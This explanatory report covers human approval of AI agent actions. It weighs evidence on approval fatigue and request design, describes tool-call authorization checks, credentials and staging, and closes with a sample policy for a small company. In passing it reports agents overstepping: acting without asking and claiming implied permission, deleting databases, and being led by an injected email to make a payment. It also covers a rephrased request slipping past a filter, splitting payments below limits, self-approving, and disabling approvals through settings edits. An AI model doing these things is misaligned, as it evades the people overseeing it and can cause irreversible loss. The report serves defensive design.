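The study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or accounts. Yan later added participants to the standing-rules group without random assignment, but excluding them made the gap slightly larger. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking employees whether they feel in control.

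### Approval in real use

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in its coding agent. This high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were wrong.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped six of the 116 it missed.

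Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment is still much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, because it shows how people responded to a request they should have refused.

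Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the ones in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users choose their own settings and may use them for different work.

If studio reviewers did as badly as these testers, approval would prevent only a small part of the expected loss. In the cost rule's example of deleting raw footage without a backup, the expected loss without review is $400. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong deletions reduces it by about $54. The review costs $10, so it is still worthwhile, but the studio is left with an expected loss of $346. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites similar evidence from a comparison of ways to supervise computer-use agents. The supervision method had more effect on how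 many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual requests. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger, but they are at least considering what the agent intends to do. An editor could approve a plan for tidying a project and then receive separate requests only for the deletions.

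Current products don't make this kind of selective approval easy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June. Users mostly had to choose between frequent approval requests and automated review that they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that required permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve a class of actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

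Claude's chatbot sometimes acted without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". In one case, it created an email draft and said the user's prompt had implied permission. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to see every request. These products may have changed since. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so many office workers will probably see fewer approval requests.

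### Why people approve the wrong action

The best-known reason people miss wrong actions is repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of software practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

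*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited. It compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second gives more oversight but a worse outcome. However, fatigue can't fully explain why people approve wrong actions. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, and those who saw ten approved overreach slightly more often than those who saw 18. People who get fewer requests have more time to think about each one, but they may still lack the information to decide well.

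Technical wording is another reason people miss wrong actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. But plain language isn't enough by itself, since Yan's requests used it throughout and people still missed wrong actions.

A reviewer may also lack context. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a good approver has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done, and foresee what the next step could cause. Hossain and colleagues tested how much a request can help with this. They gave four groups of 20 volunteers the same decisions with different displays:

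| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

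Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last change, which only reorganized that information, may have helped, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Reorganizing made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. But in the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps and felt overwhelmed by them.

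People can also trust a check that couldn't have found the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, which causes no visible failure. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more defects on some than on others. An accountant could make the same mistake by checking that a column of invoices adds up, which wouldn't reveal a missing invoice.

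Finally, reviewers may disagree about what counts as wrong. When people labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company can reduce such disagreement by giving its reviewers written examples of requests to refuse.

### Would a lawyer, accountant or sound engineer do better?

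None of the three experiments tested lawyers, accountants or sound engineers on requests from their own work. These professionals would probably do better. A sound engineer who reads "delete LV comp" will know this means the finished lead vocal, which a volunteer from the internet might not. Professionals also have more to lose, since the recording may be their own work or the filing may carry their signature.

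But expertise helps a reviewer catch an error only if the request shows the relevant details. A lawyer can see that a deadline is wrong if the request gives the date of service and the rule, but not if it says only "update calendar entry". In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), IT professionals had no clear advantage over other participants in noticing a misbehaving agent.

Professionals could also be less attentive than the volunteers because they see bad requests less often. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so participants saw one every minute or two. In a law office, one request in 200 might be wrong, and after a month of correct requests, a lawyer may expect the next one to be correct too.

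*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic showing that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt agents more often. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to check the work afterwards. Checking afterwards suits a rough audio mix, but checking a legal motion after filing it is too late.

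Professionals are probably better at noticing errors of substance, such as a concession in a letter, but not much better at noticing something the request leaves out. A firm can measure how often its own reviewers stop wrong requests by telling employees that tests will happen, then adding 20 wrong requests over several weeks, with the actions disabled. If reviewers stop 14 of the 20, their true rate is probably between 46% and 88%. Even this wide range is a better basis for d in the cost rule than a guess.

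### What an approval request should show

Suppose an editor tells an agent to free enough disk space for tonight's export, and the agent wants to empty a folder. A poor request would be:

> Run `rm -rf /Volumes/Media/Scratch/*`?
>
> Reason: free disk space
>
> Buttons: Yes / Always allow

The command permanently deletes everything in the folder, but the editor can't see what that includes. The request also offers no way to refuse. A good request for the same deletion would be:

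> Permanently delete 214 files (186 GB) from Media/Scratch?
>
> Your instruction: "Free up enough space for tonight's export." The export needs 60 GB.
>
> - Contents: 140 preview files (70 GB) and 74 camera recordings (116 GB)
> - Used by: Harbour episode 3 and a colleague's trailer
> - Free space: 22 GB now, 208 GB afterwards
> - Undo: The editing program can rebuild the previews. Last night's backup contains 43 of the recordings. The other 31, from this morning, have no copy.
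>
> Buttons: Delete all 214 files / Delete only the 140 previews / Delete nothing

An editor who reads this request will almost certainly choose the second button, which frees enough space without losing footage. The request lists the projects that use the files. A request to send an email should instead list every recipient's address and mark those outside the company.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these features than for others:

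| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Exact target | Approvals of unsafe actions fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when Hossain and colleagues added the exact details |
| Original instruction and earlier steps | Unsafe approvals fell further, to 32.5%, when they added both |
| Consequence in one statement | Unsafe approvals fell to 24.2%, but this may be chance |
| Recipients | Part of the exact details above, with no separate test |
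| Number of items | No test in these experiments, but the owner of DataTalks.Club let a deletion proceed without seeing how much it covered |
| State before and after | No test in these experiments; *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds such previews for file edits, but not for the single commands that make up most requests |
| How to undo | No test in these experiments, but *Let the Agent Do It?* and Cloudscape recommend it |
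| A button that names the action | Design advice from Cloudscape |

The untested features are still sensible, because a reviewer needs those facts to estimate the harm. But if the undo line lists a backup that doesn't exist, the editor may approve a deletion they would otherwise have refused. The backup system should supply that line, since an agent can be wrong about what is recoverable, as Replit's was. The other facts should also come from the software wherever possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that mislead the reviewer with a harmless-looking summary. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, but they haven't yet tested whether people would notice a false summary.

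A refusal should also be clear. "Delete nothing" could mean that the agent should leave this folder alone or that it should stop looking for files to delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. After a refusal, the agent could therefore ask the user to choose between "find space elsewhere" and "stop and wait for me".

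Fuller requests take longer to read and lead people to refuse a few more legitimate actions. At 33 seconds each, 20 requests a day take 11 minutes, but 500 would take more than four and a half hours. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, reduced its approval requests by 84%. The same reduction would turn 500 requests into 80, which would take about 44 minutes.

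## How are authorization rules enforced and revised?

A reviewer can refuse a wrong action only if the system stops it and sends it to them. The dependable way to do this is to run a check outside the model before every action, regardless of the model's output. Someone must also be responsible for the check's rules and update them as the tools and staff change.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a barrier

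A producer can write "never delete recordings" at the top of an agent's instructions. The model receives this as text, along with the producer's requests, the files it opens and the results from its tools, and generates its next action from all of it. The instruction makes a deletion less likely, but if the model requests one anyway, the instruction doesn't stop the harness from carrying it out. The instruction can also drop out of a long conversation, which may be what happened in the case of the Meta researcher's inbox.

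Other text that an agent reads can also compete with the instruction. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the job was only to read. The second agent pays with a valid login, and the bank cannot tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

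Instructions are still worth writing. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra almost never attacked outside targets once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Surapani and colleagues likewise treat the model's training as a useful first filter, but argue that it can't be the only one because it is probabilistic and leaves no record that anyone applied a rule.

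### One tool call, step by step

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such check, the Open Agent Passport. Suppose a customer returns a $480 microphone and the shop's agent requests a refund.

1. Identify the action. The harness pauses before running the tool call and passes it to the checking program. The call contains the tool's name, the amount, the currency and a reason code.
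2. Check the agent. The program looks up a signed list of what this agent may do. If the shop has suspended the agent, or refunds aren't on the list, it blocks the call.
3. Match a rule. The program finds the shop's rule for refunds and compares the values in the call with the limits. If there is no rule for refunds, it blocks the call.
4. Decide. The program allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person.
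5. Record. The program writes a signed log entry with the call, the decision, the reason and the time.

Steps 2 to 4 don't use a model, so the same call always gets the same decision under the same rules. The median check took 53 milliseconds, which is too short to notice. If the checking program fails, the system blocks the call by default.

Uchibeke specifies the third option in step 4 but hasn't yet built it into the published software, so a shop that wants its manager to approve refunds above $200 would have to add that option itself.

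*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a pause for human approval that IBM built into CUGA, an agent for office tasks. CUGA writes a short piece of code for each job. Before the code runs, a feature called Tool Approval scans it for tools on the company's list and waits for a person's approval if it finds one. In a demonstration, a user asks CUGA to "delete every contact in CRM", the customer database, and an earlier filter blocks the request because of its wording. The demonstration then assumes that a rephrased request gets past the filter. CUGA writes code to delete a database, and Tool Approval holds the code for approval.

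The second check works because it depends on what the code would do, not on how the user phrased the request. One weakness is that a few lines of code can call a tool 4,000 times, so the approval request should show how many records the code would affect.

### What the tests support

APort, the company Uchibeke founded, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, where the rules allowed almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

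This is weaker evidence than it looks. Uchibeke describes the hardest level as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would mean the check refused every transfer, including legitimate ones. Elsewhere the paper describes that level as allowing transfers to approved recipients within a limit, which would have been a more useful test. Participants also chose their own levels. The contest shows that the check can hold even when a model is persuaded, but not how well a company's rules would separate good payments from bad ones. In 202 attempts at the easiest level, the model never requested a transfer, so its training stopped about a quarter of the attempts at that level.

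The results for CUGA don't settle the question either. When Shlomov and colleagues switched on the whole policy system, the share of 26 business tasks completed correctly rose from 49.2% to 82.3% with one model. They didn't test Tool Approval separately, and they credit the gains to three other features. They also measured task completion, not whether the system prevented harm.

### Where the check should sit

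Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for a check, each with a different blind spot:

| Location | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool and the values in the call | Calls that take another route |
| In the harness | The task and the earlier steps | Anything done outside that harness |
| Around one tool | The values sent to that tool | Side effects inside the tool |
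| In the connector or a gateway | The account and the target | The user's instruction, and any planted text that influenced the call |
| Around the computer, as a sandbox | Files, programs and network access | Whether the user wanted this email sent |
| In the service itself, such as a bank | The record and the login | Whether a person decided on the action |

Authorization checks close to the model have more context but are much easier to bypass than checks at the bank, where the agent appears only as a customer with a valid login. It makes sense to use at least two checks. The harness running the agent can compare a payment with the bookkeeper's instruction, and the bank can block the agent's login from releasing any payment.

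Any of these checks can fail if it evaluates actions one at a time, because an agent can split a large payment into parts below the limit. Uchibeke acknowledges this gap and plans rules that keep running totals. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem: an agent is allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email, but shouldn't do one after the other. A law office could require approval for every outside email in a session once the agent has opened a client's file.

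Some actions also require earlier steps, such as confirming a caller's identity before changing their phone plan. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned the written policies for three kinds of customer service into flowcharts. A second model tracks the conversation on the flowchart and alerts the agent to missing steps. A task counted as reliable if the agent got it right in all four attempts. The average share of reliable tasks rose from 42% to 62%, and from 19% to 61% in telephone support, where the order of steps matters most. Checking actions one at a time raised the telephone support figure only to 20%.

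But the single-action check did better on an important group of airline tasks, those where the agent should have refused a change. It was reliable every time, compared with 92% for the flowchart. The flowchart is also only advisory. It stops the first unauthorized change after each customer message, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. A company could use the flowchart to guide the agent and still firmly block unauthorized changes.

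### How a rule recognizes consequences

A rule about refunds is easy to apply because the tool is called "refund", but a rule such as "never send anything outside the company" is harder because the software has to know which tools send things. Yan, whose user study compared standing rules with approvals, also tested whether a model could identify those tools.

Three people labelled 120 tools from various connectors by what each could do, such as create, delete, send or spend. A tool could have several labels. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and input fields. The model matched the people's main label for 90.0% of the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine its instructions, but matched their exact set of labels for only 69.0%. The sample was chosen to include difficult tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary connector.

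The gap between those figures matters because a tool's second effect may be the harmful one. Suppose a tool called "close ticket" marks a customer's complaint as solved and also emails the customer. If the model labels it "modify" but leaves out "send", a rule against sending won't stop the email. The model can also make the opposite mistake and label a harmless tool as one that deletes, which causes a needless request for approval or blocks useful work.

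Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the false alarms to 7%. The improvement was limited because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs.

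A small organization can avoid most of this by having a person label the tools once. Labeling the 128 tools in the Ableton server described earlier would take about an hour at 30 seconds each. A model can suggest labels and flag disagreements, but the person should make the final decision. If an update adds a tool or changes a description, the new version should be labeled "ask" until someone has reviewed it. This review matters because the description comes from whoever wrote the connector, and Yan didn't test descriptions written to mislead.

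Labels on tools also can't distinguish one call from another. An email tool has the same label whether the message goes to a colleague or a journalist, and a tool that runs typed commands can do almost anything. For tools like these, the rule has to depend on the values in each call, such as the recipient's address. If the value is a script that nobody has read, it is safest to hold the call for human review.

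### Tying an approval to its exact content

What a person approves may change before the agent acts on it. For example, a producer might approve sending "trailer_v4" to a distributor, but before the agent sends it, a colleague saves a new version under the same name that includes an unreleased song. If the approval covers only the file name, the agent will send the new version with the song in it.

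To prevent this, the checking program can compute a fingerprint, or hash, of the file when it creates the request. This is a short code that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. The program stores it with the recipient, the tool and any amount of money. Just before the action, it computes the fingerprint again and compares everything with the stored values. If anything differs, the approval is void and the producer gets a new request.

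European payment rules already tie each approval to a specific transaction. Under Article 5 of the EU's technical standards on customer authentication (Delegated Regulation 2018/389), the code a customer uses to approve an online payment becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes.

Approval to delete files should cover a fixed list. If an editor approves emptying a folder of 214 files and a camera card finishes copying into it a minute later, a command to delete "everything in the folder" will delete the new footage too. A link to a shared document poses a similar risk because the document can change after approval. Sending a fixed copy avoids this.

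An approval should also work only once and expire soon. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. For example, a partner might approve a letter to the opposing lawyer at ten o'clock, but no longer want to send the same letter after the opponent makes a better offer at noon.

The drawback is that even correcting a comma voids the approval. A company could exempt a few harmless details, such as the name of a calendar entry, but never the recipient, the attachment or the amount.

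The click on "Approve" also has to come from a person. If the request appears on a screen the agent controls, the agent could click the button itself. Sending the request to the reviewer's phone or to an account the agent can't open is safer.

### Why clicks are harder to check

A click gives only a position on the screen, so a check has to interpret the screenshot before it can apply any rule, and the guardrails tested on OSGuard often misjudged actions. The Open Agent Passport doesn't cover actions that bypass a tool interface, so it wouldn't check an agent's mouse clicks unless the harness passed each one on as a tool call, which would still contain only the position.

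In a browser, software can check a later stage, when the click has become a request to a website. Uchibeke describes a research system, ceLLMate, that does this. It uses a map of each site to translate requests into actions and blocks any that the rules don't allow. It stopped all 12 simulated attacks in its test and added 7% to 15% to the time taken. The test was small, however, and someone has to map every site. The method also can't help with a desktop program such as Pro Tools, where deleting a clip sends nothing to a website.

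When an agent controls a screen, limiting what its account can do usually works better than judging each click. Many banks let a company create a login that can prepare payments but not release them. An agent using that login can't release a payment, whether it clicks a button, types a command or uses a connector. Audio and video editing software often lacks such roles, so a studio can instead give the agent its own computer account that can read the original recordings but not change them.

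### Safeguards that can replace approval

| Safeguard | Where it helps | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Actions outside the job, old passwords left in files | Mistakes within the job |
| Staging | Wrong edits, amounts or documents | Anything already released |
| Recoverable deletion | Deleted files and records | Overwritten files |
| Separate backups | Deleted, overwritten or damaged files | Work since the last copy, time without service |
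| Delayed sending | Mistakes that someone notices quickly | Mistakes that nobody looks for |

An agent that sends payment reminders needs credentials only for reading unpaid invoices and sending email from one address, and those credentials could expire at six o'clock. Surapani and colleagues would also limit what a tool returns, for example by removing bank details from a customer's record before the model receives it.

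Short expiry stops old credentials from working. If the token that PocketOS created for its web domains had expired after that job, it would have been useless to the agent that found it. Short expiry doesn't do much to slow down an agent with a valid credential, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. It can also be too strict, because people who have to renew access every few minutes tend to grant it permanently, as they do with approval requests.

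Staging works when the person who releases the change looks at it. For edits and drafts, it is probably the best of the five because the agent can take hundreds of steps without stopping to ask for approval. Recoverable deletion, such as a holding folder, protects files only if the agent can't empty the folder. It also conflicts with any duty to erase data, so when a customer has a legal right to deletion, someone has to make sure the held copy is deleted too. Backups need a separate login so that the agent can't delete them either.

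The length of a sending delay should depend on when someone will check the outbox. If an office manager checks it at 3:30 every afternoon, almost all messages held for only ten minutes will have gone out by then, but holding routine messages until four o'clock gives the manager half an hour to stop one. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Because the action goes ahead unless the user cancels, a countdown suits actions under "proceed and report" but not those under "ask first".

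These safeguards can prevent disclosure by keeping a file out of the agent's reach or by holding a message until someone notices the wrong address, but they can't undo it. The same is true of a signed contract or a burst of noise at a concert. A company can't replace human authorization with technical safeguards for these actions, and they should get most of the reviewers' attention.

### Writing the rules down

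The World Economic Forum's playbook *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a written profile for each use of an agent. The same agent would have one profile for tidying video projects and another for sending invoices, because the possible harm differs. Each profile has seven parts: the agent's purpose and limits, the systems and data it works with, its authority, technical controls, evidence for trusting it, a log of incidents and changes, and sign-offs with review dates. The proposal is based on workshops and interviews, and the playbook reports no test of whether companies that use the profile have fewer accidents.

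The most useful tool for authorization is a register of actions with serious consequences. For each action, the company records why it matters, whether it can be reversed, who approves it and whom to ask next if that person doesn't answer. A studio's entry might read: "Deleting camera recordings could lose a day's shooting and can be reversed only from a backup. The producer approves it. If the producer hasn't answered by evening, phone the director. Keep the files in the meantime."

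Two people sign the profile, one responsible for the agent's work and the other for the risk. The World Economic Forum also wants every limit in the profile to have a matching technical control. A limit without a control is only an instruction, and marking those limits would show a company where it depends on the model following instructions.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of permission for an agent in a system that helps scientists run large computations. Under "assist", the agent only suggests changes. Under "approve", the default, it edits files in the user's project and data folders freely but asks before writing anywhere else. Under "autopilot", it would act without asking.

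Two of the agent's rules are worth copying. It asks before writing to files outside the project, because these include its own settings and an unreviewed change to them could turn off the approvals. It also asks before submitting any computation to the shared machines. This is the most important approval, and it applies even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Studio creates a new access token for each session, which limits the agent to what the user may do. But the job scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's own, so its log doesn't show which of them decided to run a job. Studio keeps separate records of the agent's activity, and stores the text of conversations and the details of tool calls only if the user agrees. That respects privacy, but a company that wants to check where its agent sent files needs those details in its log. Because the log will then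 contain confidential material, few people should be able to open it.

### When to loosen a rule

Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any kind of action to autopilot. After a computation fails and is retried, Studio asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The researchers plan to use the answers to learn which actions rarely need correction. They had no such data when they wrote the paper, so their caution seems right.

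An office can collect similar evidence from its approvals. Suppose a company requires approval for every payment reminder its agent writes. In three months, the reviewer approves 236 without changes and stops four, all addressed to customers who were disputing the bill. The company could then let the agent send reminders to customers without an open dispute and still require approval for the others. Yan recommends narrow rules of this kind, which the software could suggest after repeated decisions and the user could confirm.

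If the 236 reminders really contained no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1.3%. If a wrong reminder costs $40 and the reviewer catches 70% of mistakes, then by the cost rule each review saves at most about 36 cents, so a $1 review isn't worthwhile. For a final demand that threatens legal action, where a mistake might cost $500, a review could save up to $4.45, so the company should keep requiring review.

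The reviewer may have approved some bad reminders without reading them, so a second person should carefully check a sample of the 236 and look for complaints. The company also found the exception for disputes in the same data it is using to justify the rule, so it should start with "proceed and report" for a month before it drops the reports.

Reading a random sample of the log is more likely to find common problems than rare ones. A sample of 20 actions has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong action if 5% of the agent's actions are wrong, but only an 18% chance if 1% are. Someone should also read every refusal and every blocked call, since those show where the agent tried to do more than it was allowed to.

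The World Economic Forum calls for a new authorization when the agent's tools, scope or setting change, or after an incident. A new model should count as a change too. Permissions should have an end date, because people rarely revisit a rule that causes no trouble. An "allow" rule should become "ask" when it expires, while a "never" rule should stay in force until someone changes it.

### A policy for a small company

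A film company with six employees could write:

> Rules for our AI agent, 1 January to 30 June 2027
>
> 1. The production manager owns these rules. When she is away, the director decides.
> 2. The agent edits copies of projects, drafts emails and prepares payments. It asks before doing anything else.
> 3. It may trim, rearrange and rename clips in a copy, and export under new file names. It may send up to ten schedule reminders a day to people already on the project, and it reports them.
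> 4. It asks before it deletes or overwrites recordings or finished edits, sends unreleased footage, writes to anyone new, shares a file more widely or uploads to a new service.
> 5. Only people may pay money, change bank details, accept contracts or licences, arrange a copy of someone's voice, give anyone access, or change these rules and the agent's settings.
> 6. An approval covers the exact files, recipients and amounts shown. It can be used once, within an hour. If no one answers, the request is refused.
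> 7. The agent has its own account. That account can't release payments, change original recordings, empty the trash or reach the backups.
> 8. Every Friday the production manager reads all reports, all refusals and 20 other actions chosen at random. Once a month she restores a file from backup.
> 9. Anyone may stop the agent by switching off its account, or add a restriction. Only the production manager may remove a restriction, and she writes down why.
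> 10. From 30 June, the agent must ask before doing anything in rule 3 unless the production manager renews that rule. She reviews the rules sooner after an accident, a new model or a new connector.

Much of the enforcement comes from Rule 7. Because the agent's account can't change the originals, a person must carry out any deletion the producer has approved, or a program that can delete only the files on the approved list. Rule 4 requires a check in the harness for email and uploads. If the company's software has no such check, the agent should save its messages as drafts for an employee to send.

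Before the agent starts work, someone should try to break the rules using made-up files, for example by asking it to delete an original recording or email a stranger. They should also disable its account in the middle of a job to check that it stops. When the company replaces the agent, the owner should close its account, revoke all its access tokens and find any unfinished tasks, such as a reminder due on Thursday, so that someone else can complete them.
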